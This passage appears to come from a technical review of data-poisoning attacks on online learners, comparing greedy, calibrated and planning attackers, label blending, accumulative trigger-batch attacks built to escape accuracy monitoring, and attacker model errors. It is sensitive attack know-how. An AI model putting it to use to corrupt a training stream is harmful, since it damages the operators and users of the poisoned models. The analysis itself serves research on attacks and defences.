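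Training has become faster too. In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) adapted TD3, the successor to DDPG, to learn from many simulations at once. It solved a range of simulated humanoid robot tasks in under three hours on one graphics processor, although earlier algorithms had failed on many tasks in the same benchmark after 48 hours. A few months later, in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) needed 15 minutes and one consumer graphics card to train robots to walk over rough ground.

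Fifteen minutes is at the fast end. *FastDSAC* (2026) reports that FastTD3 took 20.2 hours for nine tasks on the same type of card, an average of about 2.2 hours each. But a small logistic regression model is far simpler to simulate than a walking robot, so an attacker could run thousands of simulated learners in parallel with little computation, and training that took 24 hours in 2019 might now take minutes.

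If it took 15 minutes, the re-planning attacker would have 3 seconds per item on a stream of 300 under the rule of equal computing time. That is less than the 8 to 15 seconds estimated above, so it would have to plan over even shorter horizons than before. But 3 seconds would be ample with a solver as fast as the best in the table. Faster technology therefore doesn't clearly favour either method in a repeat of these tests. For small learners that update daily or hourly, both methods would easily finish in the time available, and the choice would depend more on how often the attacker's goals or the stream change. A learned policy would keep its advantage when items arrive many times a second.

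An attacker could also combine the two methods. *Rollout Then Optimize* (2025) starts from a policy learned in advance and refines its output during use with one step of Newton's method, which uses first and second derivatives to improve a solution. An attacker using this approach would make a single correction for each item instead of running a full search, but would still need a model of the learner.

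## Can a one-step attack be tuned to match one that plans ahead?

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the greedy attack barely improved on leaving the data alone. Margiotta and colleagues seemingly found the opposite: greedy attacks on their online learners did almost as well as clairvoyant ones. The two greedy attacks differ mainly in how much weight they give the learner's next state. Zhang and colleagues' attacker counts it as one step among many, while Margiotta and colleagues' attacker first runs simulations to find how much extra weight it should get. In simple cases, this calibrated greedy attack recovers nearly all the benefit of planning ahead.

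### An attacker who blends labels

Margiotta and colleagues use a teacher-student model, a standard tool for studying learning mathematically. A "teacher" labels random inputs correctly, and a "student" of the same form, which is the online learner, tries to imitate it. The attacker has a target model, also of the same form, and changes only the labels:

label sent = (1 − a) × clean label + a × target label

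With a = 0 the label stays clean, and with a = 1 the learner receives the target model's output as the label. In some tests a can also go outside this range, up to 3 or down to −2. The attacker normally uses the same a for every item in a batch, so it chooses only one number per step. Zhang and colleagues' attacker had to choose values for up to 30 features.

The perturbation cost is proportional to Ca², where C sets how heavily label changes are penalized. The nefarious cost is the average squared difference between the learner's predictions and the target labels. The attack starts only after the learner has converged on clean data, which gives the attacker time to calibrate.

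Let d be the learner's position between the two models, so that d = 0 means it agrees with the teacher and d = 1 means it agrees with the target. For a linear learner with D independent features of variance 1 and very large batches, one step of gradient descent gives

d_{t+1} = (1 − η/D)d_t + (η/D)a_t

This is the running mean from the earlier sections. The blend a corresponds to the perturbation, η/D to the learning rate, and 1/C to λ. The running cost is Ca² + (1 − d)², up to a constant factor.

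### One weight for the whole future

The one-step attacker chooses a to minimise

perturbation cost now + κ × expected nefarious cost after the next update

where κ is the future weight. The attacker estimates the expected cost from inputs seen earlier.

A short argument gives the best κ for the linear learner. If the attacker keeps a constant, d settles at the same value as a. The long-run cost per step is then Cd² + (1 − d)², which is lowest at

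d = 1 / (1 + C)

The one-step attacker instead sets the derivative of its own objective to zero, which gives Ca = κ(η/D)(1 − d). When the learner has settled and a = d, this becomes

d = 1 / (1 + C / (κη/D))

The two results agree only if κ = D/η. Margiotta and colleagues obtain the same weight by solving the full control problem in continuous time. In their experiments with linear learners, D = 10 and η = 0.2, so κ = 50.

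This number is the learner's memory time. With clean data, the learner loses 2% of its remaining displacement at each step, so about 37% is left after 50 steps. The effects of one blended label on all later steps add up to 50 times its effect on the next step. The weight therefore replaces the sum of these effects with a multiple of the first one.

The derivation ignores discounting. Margiotta and colleagues assume that the period after the learner settles dominates the total cost, and they use γ = 0.995. An attacker who accounted for that discount factor would hold the learner at about 0.44 when C = 1, rather than the 0.5 given by the formula.

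### A sudden collapse, and an advantage from small batches

In the most damaging version of the attack, the target model reverses every label. The learner's weights are then (1 − 2d) times the teacher's. As long as d is below one half, they still point the right way and every prediction has the correct sign. Once d passes one half, every prediction is wrong. Since d = 1/(1 + C), this happens at C = 1. A price just above 1 leaves accuracy at 100%, and a price just below 1 reduces it to zero, although the learner's weights hardly differ between the two cases. (The formula printed in the paper has the two sides of the threshold the wrong way round.)

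With small batches, random fluctuations in the learner smooth out this jump. They also help the attacker. For inputs drawn from a normal distribution, Margiotta and colleagues find that the one-step attack with κ = D/η holds the learner on average at

d = 1 / (1 + C × P/(P + 2))

where P is the number of items per batch. The formula gives these values:

| Items per batch | Learner's position d when C = 1 | Average blend a when C = 1 | Price at which the learner ends up halfway |
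|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.545 | 0.455 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.495 | 1.02 |
| Very large | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 |

With one item at a time, the attacker moves the learner further while changing labels less than with batches of 100, because it sees each input before choosing *a*. It can change the label more where the teacher and the target disagree strongly, which has a large effect on the learner, and less where they almost agree and a change would achieve little. In a batch of 100, a single *a* has to suit all the items, so the attacker can't be selective. An attacker who sets a separate *a* for each item regains the advantage and holds the learner at 0.75 whatever the batch size.

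### How it compared with the other attacks

Margiotta and colleagues compared four attacks on synthetic streams with C = 1 and one item per batch:

- a constant attack, which uses the same a throughout, chosen in advance by simulation
- the calibrated greedy attack
- a policy trained with TD3, the reinforcement learning algorithm described earlier
- the clairvoyant attack

The experiments covered three learners: a linear model, a perceptron (a linear model whose output passes through an S-shaped function) and a two-layer neural network. The results for each learner are averages of the running cost over the last 1,000 steps of 10 streams, each 100,000 steps long. The clairvoyant attack had the lowest running cost, the greedy attack had the second lowest, only slightly higher, and the constant attack had the highest. On the linear model, the greedy and clairvoyant attackers made similar changes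 to the same items, though the greedy changes were usually a little larger.

TD3 did less well despite using far more computation. Each training episode lasted 40,000 learner updates, the policy changed every 100 updates, and the comparison used the best policy found over many episodes. TD3 also had less information than the greedy attack, because it doesn't use the learner's update rule and, on the neural network, its policy saw only the final layer. Its result is therefore weak evidence about the value of planning and mostly shows how hard such policies are to train.

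The clairvoyant result is more informative, because if an attacker who knows every future item can hardly beat the greedy attack, a realistic planner can't beat it by much either. But this evidence covers only the linear model and the perceptron. The clairvoyant attack on the neural network was too difficult to find because the optimisation problem has too many local optima, so these tests don't show how far the greedy attack on the network was from the best possible one.

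The measure also favours one-step attacks. The learner has settled long before the last 1,000 steps, so the result doesn't depend on how quickly the attacker got it there or at what running cost. Holding a learner in place requires little foresight. With very large batches, a constant value of a would be enough. With single items, the formulas above imply that the greedy attack's running cost is roughly half that of the constant attack, if fluctuations in the learner are ignored. That advantage comes from choosing the right items to change, not from planning ahead.

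### Tests on images

The experiments with real images used only greedy attacks. They show that greedy attacks work on more realistic learners, but not how they compare with attacks that plan ahead.

Margiotta and colleagues used two tasks, telling 1s from 7s in MNIST and cats from dogs in CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. On MNIST, the attacks targeted a logistic regression model with 10 features and LeNet, a small image-recognition network, both of which kept updating all their parameters. On CIFAR10, they targeted two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet18, which were pretrained on another image collection and updated only their last layer. That layer had 10 inputs, so the part under attack was about as small as the synthetic linear model.

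Accuracy collapsed in all four cases once the penalty for label changes was low enough, and smaller batches were again more vulnerable. The results for LeNet come from single runs because calibrating the weight took so long for a model that updates all its parameters. In every test, a trained teacher network supplied the clean labels as continuous scores, so the attacker could blend them smoothly, which isn't possible when each label has to be either "cat" or "dog".

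### Why greedy attacks failed in the earlier tests

Zhang and colleagues did not tune a weight in their greedy attack, so κ is 1 here. That attack would also have failed against Margiotta and colleagues' learner. In calculations made for this reference, using the large-batch linear model with C = 1 and γ = 0.995, the total discounted cost is 200 with no attack, 194 with κ = 1, 127 with κ = 50 and 124 with the best possible plan.

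The opposite check gives the same answer. Take the running-mean example again, with η = 0.01, λ = 10 and γ = 0.99, and multiply the nefarious cost in the one-step problem by κ. The attacker then adds

u = κλη(1 − (1 − η)x) / (1 + κλη²)

to each item. The true costs stay the same, and only the attacker's rule for choosing u changes. The results, again this reference's own calculation, are:

| Future weight κ | First perturbation | Where the learner settles | Total discounted cost | Long-run cost per step |
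|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | 0.10 | 9% | 908 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 50% | 511 | 2.8 |
| 30 | 2.9 | 75% | 376 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 4.8 | 83% | 415 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 9.1 | 91% | 613 | 0.91 |
| Best plan | 2.5 | 83% | 371 | 0.97 |

With a weight of 30, the attacker achieves 99% of the possible saving while solving only a one-step problem for each item. Ignoring rounding, this is slightly more than re-planning with a 40-step horizon would save.

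The best weight depends on what the attacker wants to minimise. The memory time here is 1/η = 100 steps, and a weight of 100 gives the lowest long-run cost. But it performs badly on the discounted total cost, because the attacker makes such large changes at the start that the first step alone has a cost of 91. Margiotta and colleagues' formula is therefore right for an attacker who cares only about the long run, but too aggressive for one who also counts the early steps.

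Even the best choice of the weight κ doesn't quite match the best plan, because the optimal rule, u = 2.48 − 1.98x, has two independent numbers and κ changes both together. A one-step attacker who also tuned the target could match the plan exactly by aiming at 1.24 instead of 1, with a weight of about 20. The more distant target makes up for the pull of the clean data.

The same adjustment would probably have changed Zhang and colleagues' results. In the simplified version of their artificial clustering test from the previous section, a weight of about 45 reduces the one-step attack's cost from about 3,370 to 1,270, compared with about 1,260 for the best plan. A tuned one-step attack might therefore have come close to re-planning and DDPG on that stream. No such simple calculation is available for the ten real datasets, so the tuned attack would have to be tested on them.

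### The look-ahead moves into calibration

The tuned attack looks one step ahead when an item arrives, using a weight chosen before the attack. To choose it, Margiotta and colleagues' attacker tries a range of weights on simulated streams built from past items, runs the attack for many steps with each, and keeps the weight with the lowest total cost. Through these simulations, the attacker accounts in advance for the long-term effects that the one-step problem leaves out.

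In control theory terms, κ times the nefarious cost is a crude terminal value. With an exact terminal value, even a one-step plan is optimal, as an earlier section explained. *Learning a convex cost-to-go for single step model predictive control* (2023) uses this fact to reduce multi-step control problems to one step, with a terminal value learned in advance.

In *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, Bertsekas (2024) describes the general pattern as "off-line training" followed by "on-line play". AlphaZero, for example, learns to evaluate chess positions in advance, then searches ahead from the current position during a game. Bertsekas shows that acting on an approximate terminal value amounts to one step of Newton's method on the Bellman equation. Newton's method shrinks small errors very quickly, which helps explain why a rough estimate can produce a good policy. This is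 also consistent with the table above, where any weight between 20 and 50 gives a cost within about 12% of the optimum.

Calibration takes much less computation than training a policy, because the attacker searches for one number instead of the weights of a neural network. For the running mean, trying 20 values of that number on streams of 500 items would take 10,000 simulated updates, a quarter of a single TD3 episode in Margiotta and colleagues' work. But calibration, like re-planning, needs a usable model of the learner and a sample of the stream.

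An attacker doesn't need a tuned weight if it has a fixed limit on changes at each step and no penalty for making them. The untuned greedy attack fails mainly because it changes the data too little, and this attacker has no reason to make fewer changes than the limit allows. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies such an attacker, which may flip a limited number of labels in each round. The attacker scores each label it controls by how far a flip would push the model's update away from the direction that honest data would give, then flips the labels with the highest scores.

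They prove that this choice is optimal for the one-step objective when the learner is a softmax regression (logistic regression with more than two classes) that averages its gradients. In their image tests, it generally did more damage than flipping the same number of labels at random. They did not compare it with an attack that plans ahead, and they leave the search for the best sequence of flips to future work. Using the whole allowance every time settles how much to change, but the attacker may still choose the wrong labels for the long run.

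### Where one weight is not enough

A single weight works when a perturbation's later effects are roughly a fixed multiple of its first effect. Several common situations break this pattern.

Suppose that in the running-mean example only the estimate after 300 items matters. The attacker's penalty is 1,000 times the squared distance between that estimate and the target, plus the squared size of every perturbation, with no discounting. Doing nothing gives a penalty of 1,000, while the best plan gives 166. The best plan makes small changes at first and concentrates its effort near the end, because most of the effect of an early push would fade by then. A one-step attacker with a fixed weight starts pushing at once, then has to keep perturbing the data for hundreds of steps to hold the learner in place. Even with the best fixed weight, its penalty is about 326.

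The attacker could match the best plan by raising the weight on the squared distance from about 8 at the start to 1,000 at the end. But this means tuning a schedule of 300 weights, which is close to planning the full attack. Margiotta and colleagues say their analysis doesn't cover attacks with time limits, though they expect the control approach could be adapted.

If the learner keeps two running means, with learning rates of 0.01 and 0.1, and the attacker wants to move both, the best weights are about 30 for the slow mean and 6.5 for the fast one. These give a total cost of 500, close to the optimum of 491, while the best shared weight, about 27, gives 531. The gap between shared and separate weights is modest here, but it could grow with the number of directions and the differences between them.

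A linear model has the same problem when its features have different variances, because it forgets faster in directions where the data vary more. With input variance σ², the long-run weight becomes D/(σ²η), so a direction with a tenth of the variance needs ten times the weight. Zhang et al. and Margiotta et al. both rescaled every feature to variance 1, which removes much of the problem for linear models if the features are also uncorrelated.

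Research on learning rates suggests that one-step choices can do badly in problems with many dimensions. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) compared learning rates chosen to reduce the loss at the next step with rates chosen for the long run. On a quadratic loss, the one-step choice was optimal if there was no noise or if the loss curved equally in all directions. With both noise and unequal curvature, it did much worse. It lowered the learning rate too early, which reduced fluctuations in the steep directions but left little progress in the shallow ones. In tests on neural networks, even looking 100 steps ahead gave learning rates that were too small by several orders of magnitude. An attacker makes different choices, but also faces a trade-off between fast effects and slower ones that last longer.

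In logistic regression, a nonlinear learner, the speed of forgetting changes with the model's confidence, so the right weight changes during the attack. The perceptron results suggest that one weight can still work well for a mildly nonlinear learner.

Weighting the immediate effect can't work when a change helps the attacker at first but hurts it later. In Chen and Zhu's forecasting test, the greedy attacker corrected the next forecast but threw off a later one by more. Multiplying the immediate benefit by any positive number leaves it a benefit, so the one-step attacker would still not account for the later harm.

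For neural networks, researchers first need a better benchmark, because the clairvoyant attack is too hard to compute. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) suggests one way to get it. It describes how simple neural networks train using a few summary quantities, such as the overlap between student and teacher, and solves the control problem for those instead of for every parameter. Its examples include choosing the order of training data and adjusting the amount of noise. A label-blending attack on the same kind of network would be a similar control problem.

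### Damage that arrives all at once

A tuned weight works worst when the attacker's reward is delayed. Suppose a model's operator watches its accuracy and stops training if it falls. An attacker who lowers accuracy a little at each step will be caught early. The attacker would do better to prepare the model without visible harm, then break it in a single update.

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) designed an attack of this kind in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*. During an accumulative phase, the attacker makes small changes to each batch that keep accuracy close to normal but make the model increasingly sensitive to one "trigger" batch. When the model trains on the trigger batch, its accuracy drops at once.

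They tested it on a ResNet-18 that had trained on clean CIFAR-10 images until it was 83.4% accurate. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and the attacker could change each pixel only by a limited amount. The table compares the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from a single update on a poisoned trigger batch:

| Largest change to a pixel | Trigger batch alone | After an accumulative phase |
|---|---|---|
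| 0.03 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| 0.06 | 2.5 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 11.0 |

The model lost another 2 to 3 points during the accumulative phase, before the trigger. The table leaves out a variant that did somewhat more damage, because that variant also raised the momentum setting of the learner's training algorithm, which an attacker who can only alter data couldn't do.

The paper's best-known result, a fall in accuracy from 82.1% to 27.7% in one update, comes from a different setting. There the attacker altered gradients for 1,000 steps, as in federated learning, and the batch that triggered the fall was clean. The learner limited the size of each update. Under that limit, poisoning a single update directly left accuracy at 70% or higher. With no limit, one sufficiently large poisoned update reduced accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing. Preparation therefore helps most when the attacker can't do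 all the damage in one step.

No value of κ would produce this attack. During the accumulative phase, the attacker wants the next model to stay accurate, so putting more weight on immediate damage would only expose the attack sooner, and with a weight of zero the attacker would do nothing.

Yet Pang and colleagues still compute each change one step at a time. At each step, the attacker looks for a batch that trains the model much as the clean batch would but also makes the trigger batch more harmful. That harm should be measured on the model as it will be when the trigger arrives, but the attacker doesn't know that model yet and uses the current one instead. This takes only slightly longer than an ordinary greedy attack, at 2.47 seconds per batch compared with 2.33. A one-step attack can therefore achieve a delayed effect if its objective measures progress towards it. Here the researchers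 built the foresight into the objective, which they could not have done by tuning a weight on the original one.

The attacker also has to predict or choose the trigger batch in advance, because the method uses it from the start of the accumulative phase. Otherwise, the attacker would have to prepare the model for a typical batch, which might work less well.

Adapting each change to the current model can also make the attack detectable. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compares the current model's output on each new item with that of an older saved version. The outputs differed more on poisoned items than on clean ones, and this distinction was clearer when the saved version was older. The paper's defence uses it to decide which items to correct.

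Pang and colleagues compared their attack with direct poisoning, but not with a plan that covers the whole accumulative phase. Such a plan would have to track about 11 million parameters through as many as 1,000 updates, a far larger problem than those Zhang and colleagues' solver handled. It is therefore unknown how much more damage a full plan could do.

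## What happens when the attacker's model of the stream or the learner is wrong?

All the attacks so far use a model of the stream, the learner or both. In Zhang and colleagues' tests these models were very good, because the attacker had the exact update rule and 1,000 items from the same source as the stream. A real attacker would have to guess some of this. In the running-mean example, fairly large errors about the data weaken the attack only a little, while an error about the learner can be harmless or serious depending on its direction.

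### A bound on the loss from not knowing P

Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on what the attacker loses by using a surrogate distribution P̂ in place of P. Let ε be the L1 distance between the two, which adds up the differences in probability over all possible items. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have nothing in common. Suppose that the running cost always lies between 0 and C_max, and that the attacker finds the policy that is exactly optimal for P̂. From any state, the expected total cost is then higher than that of the best policy for P by at most

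γ · C_max · ε / (1 − γ)²

The proof adapts the simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning that compares the value of one policy in two similar decision processes. For any fixed policy, let D be the largest gap, over all states, between its value under P and its value under P̂. The policy sends the same item in both cases, so the current running cost cancels. The gap can come only from the next step, where two things may differ.

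One is the probabilities of the next clean item. Every value lies between 0 and C_max/(1 − γ), so it is within C_max/(2(1 − γ)) of the middle of that range. Changing the probabilities by a total of ε therefore changes the average value by at most ε times that amount. The other is the values themselves, which may differ by up to D. The discount factor applies to both, so

D ≤ γεC_max / (2(1 − γ)) + γD, and therefore D ≤ γεC_max / (2(1 − γ)²)

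Under P̂, the attacker's policy is at least as good as the policy that is best under P. Switching from P̂ to P changes the value of each policy by at most D, so under P the attacker's policy is at most 2D worse than the best one.

This loss is measured against an attacker who knows P but not the order of future items, so the theorem doesn't bound the gap to the clairvoyant attacker. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the loss as the regret "for not knowing the real data sequence".

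If the stream consists of random draws from N distinct items, the attacker's estimate improves with every draw. After n draws, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

(2γC_max / (1 − γ)²) · √( ln(2^(N+1)/δ) / (2n) )

This shrinks as n^(−1/2), so four times as much data halves it.

### How much data the bound needs

An attack's cost is at most C_max per step, so even the worst attack has a total cost of at most C_max/(1 − γ). The bound is informative only if it is below this trivial limit, which requires ε to be less than (1 − γ)/γ, or about 0.01 when γ = 0.99.

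Sonar, one of the datasets in the experiments, has 208 records. At 95% confidence, the formula's bound comes down to the trivial limit only with about 2.9 million samples. With the 1,000 samples the attacker had, the bound is 54 times the trivial limit. A more precise estimate of ε wouldn't help much. With 1,000 samples, ε would typically be about 0.36, and reducing it to 0.01 would still take about 1.3 million samples.

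For continuous data, the theorem is no use if the attacker takes the raw collection of past items as the estimate of P. That estimate puts all its probability on a finite set of points, which has probability zero under P, so ε is always 2 however many items the attacker has seen. Zhang and colleagues point out that a kernel density estimate, which spreads each observed item over its neighbourhood, converges to P. Its error falls as n^(−s/(d+2s)), where d is the number of features and s reflects how smooth P is. With 30 features and s = 2, halving the error takes about 131,000 times as much data.

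The theorem also assumes that the attacker solves the surrogate problem perfectly, so it leaves out the planning and training errors described earlier. The bound shows that, for a finite set of items, not knowing P stops mattering to the attacker as data accumulate, but it can't explain why the attacks in the experiments did so well with 1,000 items.

### Why 1,000 items were enough

The L1 distance counts every difference between P̂ and P, even those that hardly affect the learner. For a running mean, only the mean of P matters. With the usual settings (η = 0.01, λ = 10, γ = 0.99), an error of m in that mean shifts every perturbation by about 0.49m and raises the total cost by about 24m². These figures and the other running-mean results below are this reference's own calculations.

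If clean items have a standard deviation of 1, estimating their mean from 1,000 of them typically gives an error of about 0.03, which adds only about 0.02 to a total cost of 371. An error of 0.5 would add 6. An attack on logistic regression would need a better estimate, but probably not one nearly as good as the theorem requires.

### A wrong learning rate

Suppose instead that the attacker knows the data but is wrong about the learner. In the running-mean example, the true learning rate is 0.01. The table shows what happens if the attacker assumes a rate ten times too low or too high, plans with no limit on the horizon, and observes the learner's true estimate at every step:

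| Assumed learning rate | First perturbation | Where the learner settles | Total discounted cost | Share of the possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.85 | 48% | 539 | 73% |
| 0.01 (correct) | 2.48 | 83% | 371 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 2.63 | 90% | 375 | 99% |

An attacker who assumes too low a learning rate loses about a quarter of the saving, while one who assumes too high a rate loses almost nothing. This is because a higher rate makes each perturbation move the learner further at once but also makes the effect fade faster. Without discounting, the two would cancel exactly, since adding 1 to an item has effects on the learner that sum to 1 over time, whatever the rate.

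With discounting, the total effect of a perturbation depends on the learning rate, because a slower learner's response is spread over a longer time. The discounted sum of the effects is η/(1 − γ(1 − η)), which is 0.50 at the true rate of 0.01, 0.92 at a rate of 0.1 and 0.09 at 0.001. An attacker who assumes a rate ten times too high therefore overestimates the benefit of a perturbation by a factor of 1.8, while one who assumes a rate ten times too low underestimates it by a factor of 5.5 and makes perturbations that are far too small.

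Observing the learner helps the attacker who assumes a learning rate of 0.1 but hurts the one who assumes 0.001. If each attacker instead calculates the learner's position from the wrong rate and never observes the real one, the total cost rises from 375 to 425 for the first attacker but falls from 539 to 471 for the second.

The first attacker expects the learner to be near the target within a few items, so without observations it reduces its perturbations too early. The second attacker sees the learner move faster than expected and takes this as lasting progress, so it reduces perturbations that were already too small. Without observations, the second attacker applies larger perturbations for longer.

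An attacker could make much better use of the same observations by correcting the model. For a running mean,

η = (θ_{t+1} − θ_t) / (a_t − θ_t)

so a single update reveals the true learning rate, provided that the attacker sees the parameters exactly and a_t is the only item in the update. A tenfold error would only persist if the attacker never checked. Most learners have more unknown settings than this, and working them out would take more updates.

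### When the parameters are hidden

If the attacker knows the update rule, the starting parameters and every item that the learner receives, it can calculate θ_t without seeing it. The 2019 version of Zhang and colleagues' paper lists the learner's initial model, but not its current one, among the things the attacker knows.

If the attacker is wrong about the learner's starting point, the error fades as the learner forgets. In the running-mean example, an error of 0.1 in the initial value, with everything else right, raises the total cost by only about 1.3. For a neural network the error might grow instead, because two copies with slightly different weights can respond differently to the same data.

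The attacker also can't calculate θ_t once the learner receives data that the attacker can't see. The attacker then has to infer the model from its behaviour or plan with an incomplete description of it. Margiotta and colleagues' reinforcement learning agent did the latter when it observed only the final layer of a network.

### Clean data that the attacker does not know about

Margiotta and colleagues analyse an attacker who changes the labels of only a fraction ρ of each batch but believes that these items are the whole batch. For example, a server in federated learning might add trusted data of its own. Under the calibrated greedy attack, a linear learner settles on average at

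d = 1 / (1 + C · P/(ρP + 2))

where d = 0 is the correct model, d = 1 is the attacker's target, C is the price of changing labels, and P here is the batch size. With C = 1 and batches of 100, d is 0.50 when the attacker controls everything, 0.34 when it controls half of each batch and 0.11 when it controls a tenth. Simulations matched the formula closely, and a logistic regression model trained on handwritten digits behaved similarly.

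Margiotta and colleagues note that this attacker can't compensate for the clean items because it is unaware of them. However, the ignorance may not be what weakens the attack. For large batches, a constant label change a eventually holds the learner at d = ρa. If the attacker pays only for the labels it changes, its long-run cost per step is ρCa² + (1 − d)², which is lowest at

d = 1 / (1 + C/ρ)

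The formula for the mistaken attacker gives the same value when batches are large. In that case the mistake does not hurt the attacker in the long run, and the attack is weaker only because the attacker controls less of the data.

If the cost of attacking is Ca² however few labels change, the best position is 1/(1 + C/ρ²), and the mistaken attacker pushes much too hard. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.1, its total cost is about 1.65 per step, compared with 1 if it left the data alone.

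### Streams that drift or come in runs

Like Zhang and colleagues, Margiotta and colleagues assume in their theory that clean items arrive independently. They leave correlated streams and distribution changes to later research. The running mean gives a rough idea of how much each matters.

Take the earlier example in which the clean items' average drops from 0 to −1 just as the attack begins, and give the attacker 1,000 older items. An attacker who knew the new average would have a total cost of about 696. Three others do slightly worse:

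| How the attacker estimates the average | Added cost |
|---|---|
| Uses only the old items | 24 |
| Adds each new item to the old ones | 20 |
| Uses only the latest 100 items | 7 |

Adding new items to a large old collection hardly helps, because after 300 steps the estimate has moved less than a quarter of the way. Discarding old data works better. An estimate from 100 items is noisier, but the noise adds only about 0.24 to the total cost. Even an attacker that never updates its estimate loses little, as did the frozen policy described earlier.

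Items can also come in runs, as when a news story brings in similar posts for several hours. An attacker who draws past items one at a time won't anticipate this. Suppose each clean item's expected distance from the average is 90% of the previous item's distance, in the same direction. Ignoring the pattern adds about 1.7 to the total cost, or about 15 if the figure is 99%. A pattern matters more if it lasts about as long as the learner's memory, which is 100 steps here. The attacker could preserve such patterns by sampling whole stretches of consecutive past items.

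Neither remedy is enough if honest users react to the model, as Cursor's users do, because a sample collected before the attack may poorly represent the clean data that arrives during it.

### Does a poor model call for a shorter plan?

A long plan relies on the model many times over, so it seems sensible to plan less far ahead when the model is poor. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, made this idea precise. Their planner uses a discount factor γ_p that may be lower than the true one, γ, which has much the same effect as a shorter horizon. They then judge the resulting policy by the true γ. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and the planner has n samples of what follows each action in each state, then with probability at least 1 − δ its loss is at most the sum of two terms:

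R_max · (γ − γ_p) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ_p))

(2R_max / (1 − γ_p)²) · √( ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / (2n) )

The first is the loss from short-sightedness, which disappears when γ_p = γ. The second is the loss from errors in the model, which grows with γ_p and shrinks with more data. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| is the number of policies that are optimal for some version of the model.

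|Π| makes this a form of overfitting. With γ_p = 0, only one policy can be optimal, the one that takes the highest immediate reward (barring ties). With ten states, two actions and a high enough γ_p, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could be optimal. The planner then has many more ways to choose a policy that suits the accidents of a small sample.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random problems of that size with a true discount factor of 0.99. The best γ_p was often lower than 0.99, and it rose with the amount of data. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found the same pattern.

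Zhang and colleagues' attacker has an easier estimation problem than Jiang and colleagues' planner, which must learn separately where each action leads from each state. The attacker already knows how any item changes the learner and only has to estimate one distribution, which is the same in every state. In the running-mean example, a 40-step plan does better than an unlimited one only if the attacker's estimate of the mean is off by at least about 0.7 standard deviations, the typical error of an estimate from two items.

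Research on predictive control supports planning far ahead when only the forecasts of outside disturbances are imperfect. In a poisoning attack, those disturbances are the clean items. *Predictive Control and Regret Analysis of Non-Stationary MDP with Look-ahead Information* (2024) proves that the effect of a forecast error shrinks exponentially with how far ahead the forecast looks, so distant forecasts remain useful as long as their errors grow more slowly than exponentially. *On the Regret Analysis of Online LQR Control with Predictions* (2021) recommends a short forecast window only when forecasts are poor and the disturbances are mild.

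Errors in the model of the system are more of a problem than errors in the predicted disturbances. Nguyen (2025), in *Empirical Study of Dynamic Regret in Online Model Predictive Control*, tested both on a simulated linear system. When only the disturbance predictions were wrong, the controller's extra cost compared with perfect foresight grew more slowly than the length of the run, at every error level and horizon tested. When the dynamics and the objective were also wrong, this held only if the errors were small enough and the horizon long enough.

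In other cases, a wrong model favours shorter plans. Shi and colleagues find that when a linear model is wrong, a longer horizon can raise or lower their bound on the loss, depending on the errors in the model and in the terminal value. In *HaM-World* (2026), a planner uses a learned model of simulated control tasks. When the researchers changed only the planner's horizon, it did best with 6 to 14 steps on all four tasks. With 20 steps, its scores on three of them were 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at its normal horizon.

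*Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) therefore distinguishes the effective horizon, beyond which looking further ahead brings no gain when forecasts are perfect, from the horizon that works best when forecasts are uncertain. The earlier table for the running mean shows effective horizons.

When the attacker assumes the wrong learning rate, the best planning horizon depends on whether that rate is too high or too low. An attacker who assumes a rate of 0.1, which is too high, has a total cost of 375 with an unlimited horizon and 371 with a five-step horizon, which is as good as the best attack. The short horizon does well here because two errors happen to offset each other. The high rate makes the attacker push too hard, and the short horizon makes it push less. With the correct rate, a five-step plan has a cost of 674. An attacker who assumes 0.001 already pushes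 too gently, and limiting its plans to 40 steps raises the cost from 539 to about 750.

An attacker who can't see the whole learner has less guidance. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) extends Jiang and colleagues' analysis to planners with incomplete observations, but only for problems with a finite number of states, whereas a learner's parameters vary continuously.

### Damage without a model of the learner

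Some attacks need very little knowledge of the stream or the learner. *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) studies image classifiers that learn a sequence of tasks, each with new classes, and keep no old examples. The attacker supplies the data for one task, can't see the model, and knows nothing about the earlier or later tasks.

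The attacker applies a standard image corruption, such as blur. The *base* attack corrupts every image in the task. The *bait* attack corrupts only half of the classes, so that the model can tell classes apart by the corruption without learning what the objects look like. The table gives final accuracy, in percent, on CIFAR-10 images split into five tasks of two classes each, with the third task poisoned. The learner uses Learning without Forgetting, a method meant to protect old knowledge.

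| Attack | Two earlier tasks | Poisoned task | Two later tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3 | 50.2 | 63.9 | 60.5 |
| Base | 59.1 | 39.9 | 65.4 | 57.8 |
| Bait | 43.8 | 41.9 | 50.2 | 46.0 |

The bait attack did far more damage, although it corrupted half as many images. It also harmed tasks the attacker had never seen. When the model trained on all ten classes together, the same corruption barely affected the other eight.

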